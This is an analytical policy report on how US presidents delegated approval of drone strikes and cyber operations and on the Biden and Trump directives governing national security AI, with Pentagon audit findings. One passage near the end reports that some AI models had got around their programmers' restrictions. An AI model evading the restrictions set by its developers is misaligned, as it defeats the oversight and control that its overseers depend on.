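| Trump, 2017 | President for new groups and some other cases; operating principles set the level for strikes | Near certainty about non-combatants; standard for the target's presence censored | Within 14 days of the end of an operation or campaign |
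| Biden, 2022 | President for country plans and names | Near certainty about the target and about non-combatants | At once, then at 48 hours and seven days |
| Trump, 2025 | Senior officers, for designated targets | Not public | Not public |

The reporting deadlines changed as much as the approvals. Obama had required prompt notice to Congress of each operation, with an update on approved targets at least every three months. Under the 2017 rules, each set of operating principles had to include some provision for notifying White House staff and Congress, but the agency proposed the terms. Because a campaign can run for months, a full report could arrive long after the first mistake.

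### Cyber operations: PPD-20 and NSPM-13

Offensive cyber operations disrupt or damage computers and networks that belong to someone else. Obama's October 2012 directive on them, PPD-20, the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, required the president to approve any operation "reasonably likely" to have significant consequences. These included loss of life, significant damage to property, retaliation against the United States, serious economic harm and serious damage to foreign policy. The last category could be read broadly, since almost any attack on a foreign network may anger a foreign government. But the head of the department that wanted to carry out the operation judged whether it met the test.

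Obama also required the consent of countries where the effects would occur, except in self-defence, in military action he had approved, or when he decided the need was great enough. In an emergency, the defence secretary could act against an imminent or ongoing attack without waiting for the president, provided the action was non-lethal and unlikely to have significant consequences.

In 2018 Trump replaced PPD-20 with the classified National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which outsiders know mainly from officials' descriptions. At a conference covered in Breaking Defense's *Trump Eases Cyber Ops, But Safeguards Remain* (2018), Grynkewich, an officer on the Joint Staff, said the old process ran through the National Security Council "and all the way up". Under the new one, he said, the president could delegate certain powers to the defence secretary "for a particular mission",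 within policy limits. The Pentagon's general counsel later spoke of "well-defined authorities" for time-sensitive operations, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, the secretary of defense conducts such operations "when appropriately authorized". Congress's wording lets the president require approval for each operation or grant it in advance.

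In 2022 Biden's officials worked on a revision that would bring the State Department into these decisions. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who co-chaired a commission on cyber policy, objected that this would slow the military's response, according to SC Media's *Reduced DOD cyber oversight criticized*.

In August 2026 Trump delegated approval further, to officials below cabinet rank. Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), one official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security may approve operations that vetted private companies carry out against foreign criminal groups. They must coordinate with each other and approve every operation in writing. They may not approve any operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law.

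That list is much shorter than Obama's. It leaves out economic harm and damage to foreign relations, which under PPD-20 meant that even law enforcement operations had to go to the president. Trump also told officials to assume that a criminal group is independent of any foreign government unless clear intelligence shows a connection, so a diplomat who only suspects one will find it hard to object. The State Department takes part in the procedure for avoiding clashes between agencies, but a classified annex governs how that works. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the memorandum lacks details that "will make or break the effort".

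### One operation under both procedures

A hypothetical case shows what the move from PPD-20 to NSPM-13 could change. Hackers working for a hostile government rent a server in a friendly country and switch to a new one every 30 days. Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, finds the server on the day the hackers start using it and wants to wipe it. The host government has not consented and may be angry, so the defence secretary judges that serious foreign policy consequences are likely. Under PPD-20, the case must therefore go to the president. The emergency rule does not apply because no attack is imminent.

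Suppose that the president has already authorised the secretary, under NSPM-13, to disrupt this group's servers abroad, and that the authorisation requires no new consultation with the State Department, although a real one might. The numbers of days are also assumptions.

| Step | Days under PPD-20 | Days under NSPM-13 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Command plans the operation and its lawyers review it | 10 | 10 |
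| Defence secretary decides | 1 | 1 |
| Other departments review the plan | 14 | 0 |
| Deputies and principals meet | 10 | 0 |
| President decides | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 38 | 11 |

Under PPD-20, approval arrives eight days after the hackers have moved, while under NSPM-13 Cyber Command wipes the server with 19 days to spare. NSPM-13 saves time because agencies debate the authority once instead of before every operation. If the original grant of authority also took 27 days of review, a single operation would need as much review as before, but ten operations would need 27 days in total instead of 270.

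Suppose the American ambassador knows that the same data centre holds a hospital's patient records. Under PPD-20, the State Department could raise this when it reviewed the plan, then with the principals and, if they disagreed, with the president. Under the delegated procedure, the department had its chance to object when the president considered the grant, before anyone knew which server or even which country would be involved. Unless the secretary chooses to ask the ambassador anyway, the ambassador may first hear of the operation from the host country's foreign ministry.

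### Why the results are hard to trace to the rules

Supporters of delegation expect it to produce more and faster strikes, and the number of strikes did rise under Trump. Africa Command reported 35 airstrikes in Somalia in 2017 and 63 in 2019. But in March 2017 Trump had declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which exempted them from Obama's rules months before he replaced those rules. The administration also wanted a more aggressive campaign and might have approved more strikes under any procedure. There is less evidence for 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* could not establish when the new policy took effect or how many operations had used it.

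Civilian deaths are no easier to attribute. Obama's standard of near certainty applied to what officials believed before a strike, and they could be wrong. In January 2015 a CIA strike in the Afghanistan-Pakistan border region killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto, whose presence the agency had not detected. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, asked how such strict standards could be reconciled with accounts by witnesses and journalists of many bystander casualties, and whether the president had waived the rules in particular cases. If he had, deaths in those cases would reveal little about how well the rules worked.

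A defence official told CBS News that the 2025 change could damage terrorist groups faster but would raise the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. This prediction will be hard to test. If civilian deaths rise, the approval rule will be only one of several possible causes, because other safeguards changed at about the same time. The top military lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force were dismissed, and Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) describes a systematic weakening of the posts and mechanisms meant to keep American forces within the laws of war. Even counting strikes may be difficult. Sterman's *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (2026) discusses reports of renewed American drone strikes in Yemen that officials have denied.

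The cyber record is no clearer. *National Security Decision Making in the Age of Technology* (2021), an article that favours faster approval, argues that restraint and slow responses before 2018 had encouraged adversaries. It also concedes that the United States had still not reached an acceptable level of cyber security, citing the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier. That attack came almost three years after NSPM-13, which makes it hard to call delegation a success, but it does not show that delegation failed, since attacks might otherwise have been worse.

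Diplomatic harm is the least visible. A government that quietly agreed to an American strike or cyber operation on its territory has reasons not to mention it, and a government may never learn of a cyber operation it did not agree to.

### The arguments on each side

Supporters of central approval think commanders see too little of the political and strategic context. Obama's procedure asked separately whether a target was lawful and whether attacking it was wise, and departments had to weigh the country's wider political interests before answering the second question. Biden similarly said his review was meant to keep operations consistent with American values and broader security aims. An essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal, criticised Hegseth's attacks on rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. It argued that these rules fit the use of force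 to "larger strategic concerns" and help preserve public trust in the military.

People who favour delegation think the White House is too slow and too far away. An official told Air Force Times that military leaders considered the White House's role in approving strikes under Biden "outsized" and blamed it for slow responses when targets were available only briefly. Brian Hughes, a National Security Council spokesman, complained of "Biden-era bureaucracy" in the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025). Gallagher argued that NSPM-13, which covers cyber operations, gave the Pentagon speed and agility that helped deter Russia, according to WisPolitics. He also thought it balanced "delegation and accountability" well.

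Some critics oppose lethal strikes outside war zones, however they are approved. Hina Shamsi of the ACLU wanted Biden to end them, and dismissed changes to the procedure as tinkering with the bureaucracy of an unlawful programme.

The case for delegating approval depends largely on how quickly a target disappears and how far the damage from a mistake can spread. The hackers' server is gone within a month, so a five-week review has the same effect as a refusal. An agency that has watched a person for months can often watch for another week, and a mistaken killing cannot be undone. Delegation is therefore easier to defend for repeated, limited cyber operations than for killing people in countries where the United States is not at war.

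The strike rules have more trouble meeting Gallagher's second principle, accountability. A president who gives up approval beforehand can compensate by requiring quick reports afterwards, as Eisenhower tried to do when he told commanders to report any nuclear use at once. Trump's 2017 rules lowered the level of approval but also lengthened the deadline for reports. The need for faster strikes cannot justify the longer deadline, because commanders can strike sooner without reporting later.

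### What the next president can undo

Obama's strike guidance lasted a little over four years. Trump's lasted just over three before Biden suspended it, and the next administration began loosening Biden's policy within weeks of his leaving office. None of these changes needed a vote in Congress, and the public often learned of them late.

The government released a redacted version of Obama's full guidance in August 2016, more than three years after he issued it and under pressure from a lawsuit. The Trump administration would not acknowledge that its 2017 rules existed until a federal court ruled against it in September 2020, according to the ACLU. Biden's officials released them the following spring. The National Security Agency refused a request for PPD-20 from the privacy group EPIC (2013), and the public could read it only because The Guardian published a leaked copy.

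Members of Congress also had to wait more than 17 months to see NSPM-13. Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman who had pressed for access, said after reading it that he was more confident that the necessary checks were in place. Secrecy had thus kept him from being reassured, as well as shielding the policy from criticism.

Presidential rules on military AI are just as easy to replace, as Trump showed in June 2026 when he issued NSPM-11. But AI rules may be harder to tighten than to loosen. When Biden suspended the 2017 strike rules, the same aircraft could fly the next day under stricter orders. If one president lets suppliers build thousands of weapons that choose targets without a radio link, the next can ground them or restrict where they fly, but a new memorandum can't give them the link they would need to get headquarters' approval before a strike.

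## The White House directives on national security AI, 2024 to 2026

Biden and Trump each issued a general directive on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024, and Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. Both presidents wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly and people to be accountable for its use. They differed mainly over what an agency had to do before using a system and what it then had to report to the White House.

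### What Biden prohibited and restricted

Biden called for a memorandum on national security AI in his October 2023 executive order on AI. The White House issued it a year later as the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It ran to nearly 40 pages, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The memorandum covered military use, visas for foreign scientists, computing power and espionage against AI companies. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained the detailed rules for agencies. These rules applied to AI in national security systems, the computer systems that handle classified information or support military and intelligence work.

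The framework had nine prohibitions, including the one on nuclear launch. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, to unlawfully suppress free speech, or to unlawfully disadvantage someone because of race, sex or religion. They could not use it to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to read people's emotions without a lawful and justified reason. AI could not make the final decision on an asylum claim. Analysts could not circulate intelligence based solely on AI output without warning the reader.

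The remaining prohibition barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an air strike or other attack, or to check whether non-combatants were present, unless they had rigorously tested the system for that purpose and trained staff oversaw the estimate. Several of the other bans applied only to acts that were already unlawful, but this one added a requirement.

Biden's framework allowed "high-impact" uses of AI with safeguards. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks, for example to national security, human rights or safety. Agencies had to presume that AI use was high-impact in seven kinds of activity, such as identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military action, or classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. The framework left AI inside autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's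 own policy, Directive 3000.09. It therefore mattered most for decision-support systems and general-purpose models.

For every high-impact use, an agency had to follow twelve minimum practices. It had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and drop the use if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. It had to test the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have people outside the development team evaluate it. Operators had to learn how the system was likely to fail, and the agency had to guard against automation bias. It then had to keep monitoring the system and give staff a way to report unsafe uses.

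### AI officers, boards and waivers

Biden gave most of this work to a chief AI officer in each agency. The officer normally chaired an AI governance board of senior officials responsible for law, privacy, budgets, purchasing and the agency's main mission. Agencies that lacked an officer or a board had 60 days to put them in place.

The chief AI officer had to promote AI and remove barriers to it, but also manage its risks. The officer could waive any minimum practice for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. One ground for a waiver was that the practice would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An officer whose superiors wanted quick results would have had a motive to grant waivers on that ground.

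Biden addressed this problem with reporting requirements. The officer could not waive a prohibition or delegate the power to grant waivers, and had to justify each waiver to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. Departments had to publish the number of waivers every year, and agencies had to send the adviser an annual inventory of their high-impact uses.

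The chief AI officers of eleven departments and agencies formed the AI National Security Coordination Group. The officers from the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence co-chaired it. Its job was to "consider ways to harmonize" rules on buying, approving and testing AI, and to report to the national security adviser each year. It could not refuse a system or overrule a department.

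### The four pillars of NSPM-11

The White House organised Trump's memorandum around four "pillars". The first, adoption, directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". Under the second, adaptation, they should start from commercial or open-source AI, use a range of suppliers, and customise or build their own systems where commercial ones do not meet their needs.

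The third pillar, assurance, requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps working outside the conditions it was meant for. Steerable means that people can shape the system's internal behaviour towards set objectives, and controllable means that they can monitor it and take corrective action. Agencies must also test their systems and make sure that no supplier can disable them.

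The fourth pillar, accountability, forbids agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders, directors and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations" at every level of command. Horowitz takes this to mean that commanders must ensure the appropriate use of AI in general. Read strictly, "these obligations" are the ones in the same paragraph, on speech, bias, surveillance and privacy. Under that reading, military law would still cover a commander who orders an unlawful strike, but the memorandum would give commanders little guidance on what to check before trusting AI in combat.

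If a military command wanted to use software to count the people in a building from drone video before a strike, Directive 3000.09 would not apply, because the software is not a weapon. Biden's framework would have required rigorous testing for that task before the software was used, and trained staff would have remained responsible for the count. Trump also requires rigorous testing, but he left the methods to be written later and, unlike Biden, included no rule specifically on casualty estimates. Both presidents would want a person to answer for the error if the software missed someone.

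### Deadlines and results

Trump set four tasks due within 90 days and seven due within 120. In *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Freedberg (2026) describes the result as a sweeping revision of Biden's guardrails on military AI.

| Due in 2026 | Task | Who leads | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09 | Defence secretary | A new public directive |
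| About 3 September | General policy on AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; budget director | A published policy |
| About 3 September | Classified annex | Not stated | Nothing, unless officials confirm it |
| About 3 September | Plan for computing power, with a test range for AI | President's science adviser; budget director | Perhaps a summary |
| About 3 October | Faster purchase of models from several suppliers | Defence secretary; intelligence chiefs | New purchasing rules |
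| About 3 October | Partnerships with companies to secure advanced AI | Defence and energy secretaries; director of national intelligence; director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Company announcements |
| About 3 October | Start exchanging data and models between agencies | The same four officials | Very little |
| About 3 October | Start forming a reserve of outside AI experts | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Recruitment notices |
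| About 3 October | AI curriculum for national security staff | Director of national intelligence; defence secretary | Course notices |
| About 3 October | Joint strategy on AI risk, with basic security practices | Director of national intelligence; defence secretary; NSA director | A published strategy, after White House review |
| About 3 October | Standard methods for testing AI | Defence secretary through the NSA director; director of national intelligence | Published methods, where appropriate |

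It is unclear whether officials met any of these eleven deadlines. No revised Directive 3000.09 appears to have become public by early December 2026, and the other results are harder to trace. Lack of news is weak evidence of delay, because officials could have completed several of the tasks without announcing it. For instance, the testing methods only had to reach White House reviewers by October, and a single meeting might count as starting to form the reserve of experts.

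Trump's schedule also left a gap, because he rescinded NSM-25 and its guidance immediately but allowed 90 days for the general policy to replace them. For at least part of that time, agencies had the four pillars and their own internal rules but no detailed common rules. Biden's schedule included a similar wait, since the minimum practices became compulsory only after 180 days, on 22 April 2025, three months after he left office.

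### Who decides, and what the White House hears

| Question | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Agencies on each use, with waivers from the chief AI officer; deputy heads of departments on the framework | Agency heads and commanders on each use; defence secretary on weapons rules; Committee on National Security Systems and budget director on the general policy |
| At which stage? | Mostly before use, then through monitoring | Mostly at purchase and testing, then through commanders during use |
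| What is the White House told? | Waivers within three days; high-impact uses every year | Exceptions for suppliers within 30 days; drafts of the risk strategy and testing methods |
| Who can stop a system? | The agency; the chief AI officer, by revoking a waiver | Commanders and agency heads, by taking corrective action or ending a contract |

A president can intervene under either directive, but only after hearing of a problem. Both presidents asked for prompt reports on exceptions, Biden to monitor how agencies used AI and Trump to monitor their contractors. Biden's national security adviser was to be told whenever an agency skipped a safeguard. Under Trump's memorandum, an agency head must notify the national security and science advisers in writing whenever the agency keeps a supplier that the memorandum would otherwise make it drop.

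The difference may be smaller than it looks. Trump ordered that the general policy include reporting requirements, so an inventory of risky uses could return. His two advisers also review the joint risk strategy before publication, along with the budget director and the national cyber director. The science adviser and the cyber director review the testing methods before they are issued. The memorandum does not explicitly let reviewers reject a document, but an adviser who speaks for the president can probably hold one back.

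### Working without a standing council

The published text of NSPM-11 does not replace the Coordination Group with another body. Instead, Trump assigned tasks directly to departments and told them whom to consult. The White House did not lose a veto through this change, because the group never had one. A secretary with a task and a deadline can also start work without waiting for eleven chief AI officers to agree.

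Departments still have to coordinate a great deal. Three officials must write the joint risk strategy in coordination with three cabinet secretaries, and four people at the White House then review it. With ten officials involved and three in the lead, it would be hard to say who was responsible if the strategy came out late or weak.

Two permanent bodies could settle some disagreements, though neither exists mainly to deal with AI. One is the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for those systems and has to help write the general AI policy. Trump re-established it on 12 June, a week after NSPM-11, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). According to SecurityWeek's *White House Issues Memo to Bolster NSS Cybersecurity*, the memorandum also sets out who is responsible for the systems' cybersecurity. The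 other body is the National Security Council, which a 2025 White House order describes as the president's "principal means for coordinating" departments.

The loss is more likely to affect small matters. Suppose the Pentagon finds that a language model invents place names when it translates from one language, and the NSA uses the same model. Both agencies' chief AI officers sat in the Coordination Group, and Biden had told the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to develop procedures for sharing such warnings about contractors' systems. Trump wants agencies to share more data and models, so a fault in one system may spread further. His memorandum has no similar instruction to share warnings, although the general policy could provide one.

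Some departments also have a smaller role in NSPM-11. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government work, finds no mention of the Commerce Department in the memorandum and only one task for the State Department, on working with allies. State had belonged to the Coordination Group. Its views might still reach the White House because Marco Rubio was both secretary of state and national security adviser when Horizon wrote in June, but someone holding both jobs has limited time to review drafts.

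Nguyen describes the absence of the Commerce Department as a change of method. In his account, Biden sent advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while Trump brings testing inside the national security agencies. This contrast holds for tests of whether a model could endanger the public, but Biden had already left the agencies concerned to evaluate AI that the government itself planned to use in national security.

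### Did the earlier rules slow adoption?

Trump argues that NSM-25 added "undue bureaucracy", slowed the adoption of AI and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. In its fact sheet, the White House also complained of "ideological mandates". The complaint about bureaucracy is plausible, because twelve practices, a board and an annual inventory take staff time, and an official who fears blame may avoid using a new system.

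Neither the memorandum nor the fact sheet names a system that the rules delayed, though some examples may be classified. The dates also weaken the claim that the rules caused delays, because the minimum practices became compulsory under Trump, who left NSM-25 in place for more than 16 months. Officials should be able to point to delays from that time unless agencies ignored the practices, in which case the practices can't have slowed them much.

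NSM-25 was also meant to speed up the adoption of AI. Biden set up a working group on faster and simpler purchasing, told agencies to approve AI systems more quickly, and wanted the government to have "a wide range of AI systems" available. That aim is hard to reconcile with the claim that his memorandum fostered dependence on one supplier. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, warned that without faster deployment the country risked "squandering our hard-earned lead", according to GovCIO Media's *New White House Memo Directs National Security Agencies on AI*.

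The administration's other argument is that accountability belongs in the chain of command, which in the fact sheet runs from the American people through their elected president to the soldier. This argument has merit because if a board approves a system and a commander uses it, each can blame the other when it fails, and voters can hold neither to account. A commander who alone must answer for the result has a strong reason to ask hard questions before using the system.

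But commanders can't answer for faults they have no way to find. The officer in charge of a strike did not train the model, may never see its test results and knows only how it performed in the cases they handled. Biden's framework addressed this by requiring the agency to test the system and train its operators before the officer used it. The framework also left military decisions with the chain of command, and one of its stated purposes was to keep AI use within "a responsible human chain of command and control". Agency testing and command responsibility could work together, and may do so under NSPM-11 if the new testing methods are demanding enough.

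### The civil liberties criticism

Four days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the privacy group EPIC objected that he had removed a framework of concrete safeguards and put nothing comparable in its place. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) contrasts Biden's prohibitions and minimum practices with NSPM-11's general instruction to respect the Constitution and privacy law, which gives agencies little guidance on how to do so.

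The administration can reply that the detail was still to come. Trump told the officials writing the general policy to stay as close as appropriate to M-25-21, the budget office's April 2025 memorandum on AI in civilian agencies. That memorandum kept chief AI officers, governance boards and minimum practices for high-impact AI, so if the general policy follows it closely, much of Biden's structure will return. But the words "to the extent appropriate" let the officials leave out whatever they think is unsuited to secret work. EPIC's objection grows stronger the longer the public cannot see a policy.

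EPIC also criticised a reference in NSPM-11 to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". Constitutional rights and privacy protections also cover many non-citizens in the United States, such as permanent residents. Trump cannot remove those protections by memorandum, and another clause refers to the Constitution without limiting it to citizens. But an analyst looking for guidance could read the narrower phrase literally and apply the protections only to citizens.

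Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) ranks Trump's bans on censorship, bias and unauthorised surveillance among the clearest civil liberties commitments in any American AI policy document, but notes that no reporting or oversight body exists to enforce them. The praise seems too generous, because a ban on "unlawful" surveillance adds little to the law, and executive officials largely decide what is "authorized". Biden's rule against tracking people solely for exercising their rights gave analysts a more definite standard.

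Biden and Trump both stated that their rules gave nobody a right to sue, so compliance depended on officials monitoring one another. Biden had required agencies to have privacy and civil liberties officers who received complaints, recorded misuse and reported at least once a year, in public as far as secrecy allowed. Trump ended the special AI duties that Biden had given these officers, but the officers remained because they also exist under a separate law.

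Some supporters of AI safeguards welcomed the new memorandum. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco praised the updated military policies and the hiring of technical experts. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

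### Who sets the limits

For Nguyen, the main unresolved question is whether the company that built the model, the executive branch, the courts or Congress has the authority to decide what AI may lawfully do. He wants Congress to write the surveillance ban, the accountability rules and the revised weapons policy into law, and to pay for independent evaluation.

Congress could set a few basic limits by statute and leave the technical detail to the agencies. This would help answer an objection Trump's officials could raise, that AI changes too fast for statutes. Trump ordered annual reviews of the weapons directive and related guidance to keep up with that change, and Congress rarely revises a law every year. The repeated changes to the drone-strike rules support Nguyen's case for statutes.

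Horowitz, who found more continuity than change in the memorandum, doubts that people will trust the White House to carry it out. He argues that a system of human accountability works only if those in charge respect institutional checks, and he thinks the administration has acted as though executive power had no limits. No wording could fully remove that doubt, but regular reports to Congress on how agencies use AI would at least give members some evidence. The published memorandum does not require such reports.

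Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, finds Trump's recent directives more cautious than his earlier policy. In January 2025 Trump told officials to end Biden's measures regulating advanced AI, and his action plan that July called for fewer rules, citing a race with China. On 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11, he signed an executive order under which the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily submit them for government review before release. Klare links the shift to models that had got around their programmers' restrictions, to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, and to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that hackers could use it to do serious harm.

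Klare is right that Trump has become more cautious since 2025. Small Wars Journal can still reasonably describe NSPM-11 as a move from caution to speed, because it is comparing the memorandum with Biden's 2024 rules. Trump's caution mostly concerns defective models and suppliers with their own aims. He has so far published fewer specific restrictions than Biden did on officials and officers who might misuse a working model.

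## The Pentagon's AI office and its review of autonomous weapons

Most of the work that Trump ordered in NSPM-11 falls to the Pentagon. Its central AI office writes guidance, runs shared software and advises the secretary of defense, but the armed services apply most of that guidance themselves. Three top officials can block certain autonomous weapons through a procedure called senior review, which requires their approval before development and again before fielding.

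### From the Joint AI Center to the Super Intelligence Office

The Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 and put it under the chief information officer, who is responsible for the department's computer systems. The centre was to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year. Its own first projects were modest ones, such as predicting when equipment would need repair and helping with disaster relief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

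In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary, ordered the centre to merge with three other offices that handled data, analytics and software. The new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office began work in February 2022 and reported directly to Hicks. This gave it influence within the Pentagon, because the head of an AI office mostly has to persuade the services, while the deputy secretary, as the department's second-ranking official, can settle disputes between them.

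On 14 August 2025 Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, moved the office down a level, to the under secretary for research and engineering. Feinberg wanted research, engineering and everyday use of AI under one official, so that units would get new systems sooner. The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Joint AI Center, thought it was a signal to the armed forces that AI was not a priority.

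Andrew Mapes, the office's acting deputy head, disagreed. He argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office could now concentrate on delivering AI, partly because it no longer had to maintain its own business office. He and Shanahan could both be right, since an office may build software faster with support from an under secretary's engineers and still find it harder to make the Army change its plans.

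The similar case of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, supports Shanahan's view. The unit once reported to the same under secretary. Senior officials reportedly complained that this "impeded its influence", and Congress then required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could consider the same change for the AI office.

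The office took its present name, the Super Intelligence Office, in November 2026. Trump had ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on their websites and in reports and job titles. Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name marks no technical advance and changes no existing law. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that would exceed human abilities.

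The leadership page on the office's redesigned website lists only Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, and Mapes, now principal deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who directs the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built command software that American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. A source inside the office said that the Army colonel in charge of Maven had left the post and that several other senior jobs were vacant.

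The secrecy need not weaken Hegseth's own control, since he can presumably find out who runs Maven. But members of Congress, suppliers and the troops who use the software have a harder time knowing who is answerable for it. The secrecy is also in some tension with NSPM-11, in which Trump made specified levels of command accountable for AI.

### What "Responsible AI" came to mean

The AI office oversees Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for making its AI systems safe and trustworthy. The programme began with five ethical principles that the secretary adopted in February 2020. One of them, "governable", requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A June 2022 plan turned the principles into 64 sets of tasks, called "lines of effort", and divided them among the department's offices. The AI office gives guidance, while the services and defence agencies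 carry out their tasks with their own people and money.

Hegseth shifted the emphasis to speed with an AI strategy in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, describes the strategy's main points in *Artificial Intelligence*, its audit of 14 October 2026. Hegseth called for an "AI first" fighting force on a wartime footing, set new timelines for development, and wanted officials to measure how much each new system helped the mission. He also told the AI office to bring its existing policies into line with the strategy.

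Under the strategy, Responsible AI means using models free from supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses. On 9 January Hegseth also told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. Unlike the 2020 principles, which limited the Pentagon's own use of AI, the new policy limits what suppliers can forbid. It adds no guidance to help officers judge whether a lawful use is also safe.

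### The inspector general's findings in 2024

The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog, had already found that the AI office lacked basic documents. The inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) reports that by June 2024 the office had worked for more than two years without a charter, although the deputy secretary had wanted one by 1 June 2022. An instruction on AI policy was also still a draft.

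Because of the gap, investigators found, more than 60 official documents still gave duties to the four offices that had merged, and the new drafts dealt with only six of those documents. The AI office and the chief information officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" included, and so about which of them was responsible for it. Officials blamed the delay on the amount of consultation required and a staff shortage in the office that publishes policy.

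The investigators read policies and interviewed officials from four headquarters offices. They had also planned to examine how the AI office bought and developed AI, but narrowed the work to strategy and policy when they saw what was missing. Their evidence therefore covers who was supposed to do what, and shows little about how well any AI system performed.

The AI office's acting policy chief conceded that the department might not be getting the full benefit of AI, but blamed the department's separate, poorly connected organisations rather than the lack of an implementation plan. The DoD Inspector General replied that the evaluation had produced no evidence for that explanation. The AI office then supplied a finished plan and promised to issue the policy.

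### The GAO audit of October 2026

By the time GAO reported, the AI office had its charter, but GAO found that the Responsible AI Working Council beneath it did not. The council is a coordinating body, in existence since May 2021, where the services and agencies compare problems and methods. It held no meetings from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the audit at length, reports GAO's warning that without a charter the council "is at risk of lapsing again".

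Officials from the AI office said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department ran into problems that they thought the council could have helped with. The Joint Staff, for example, had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn what others were doing as it set up its own oversight. The council had no power to refuse a system, but without its meetings the department lost a way to share knowledge.

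The Pentagon authorised ten posts for Responsible AI in 2023, including an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during the reorganisation that followed the move to the research under secretary. In April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete, almost four years after it came out.

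The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. The three Responsible AI staff were never meant to follow every use, because the services do most of the checking. The vacancies matter more for tools and advice that every service needs, such as the Responsible AI tools that a Marine Corps respondent said were not available on classified systems.

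GAO surveyed ten organisations to see how the services did their share: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force, two combatant commands and three defence agencies. Each answered questions about one use of AI. These included AI agents and software that recognises targets automatically. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives most of the results.

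| Safeguard for the selected use | Answers from ten organisations |
|---|---|
| At least one step to put governance in place | 10 yes |
| Oversight bodies set up in guidance, or a start made | 9 yes |
| Oversight activities set up in guidance, or a start made | 7 yes |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Operational risks identified | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said none did |

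The organisations had made more progress in creating oversight bodies than in defining what those bodies should check. Nine had at least begun to set up such bodies, but four had not identified any operational risks. An Air Force respondent said that suppliers did not reveal enough about the data and algorithms in their models, which is a problem no board can solve alone.

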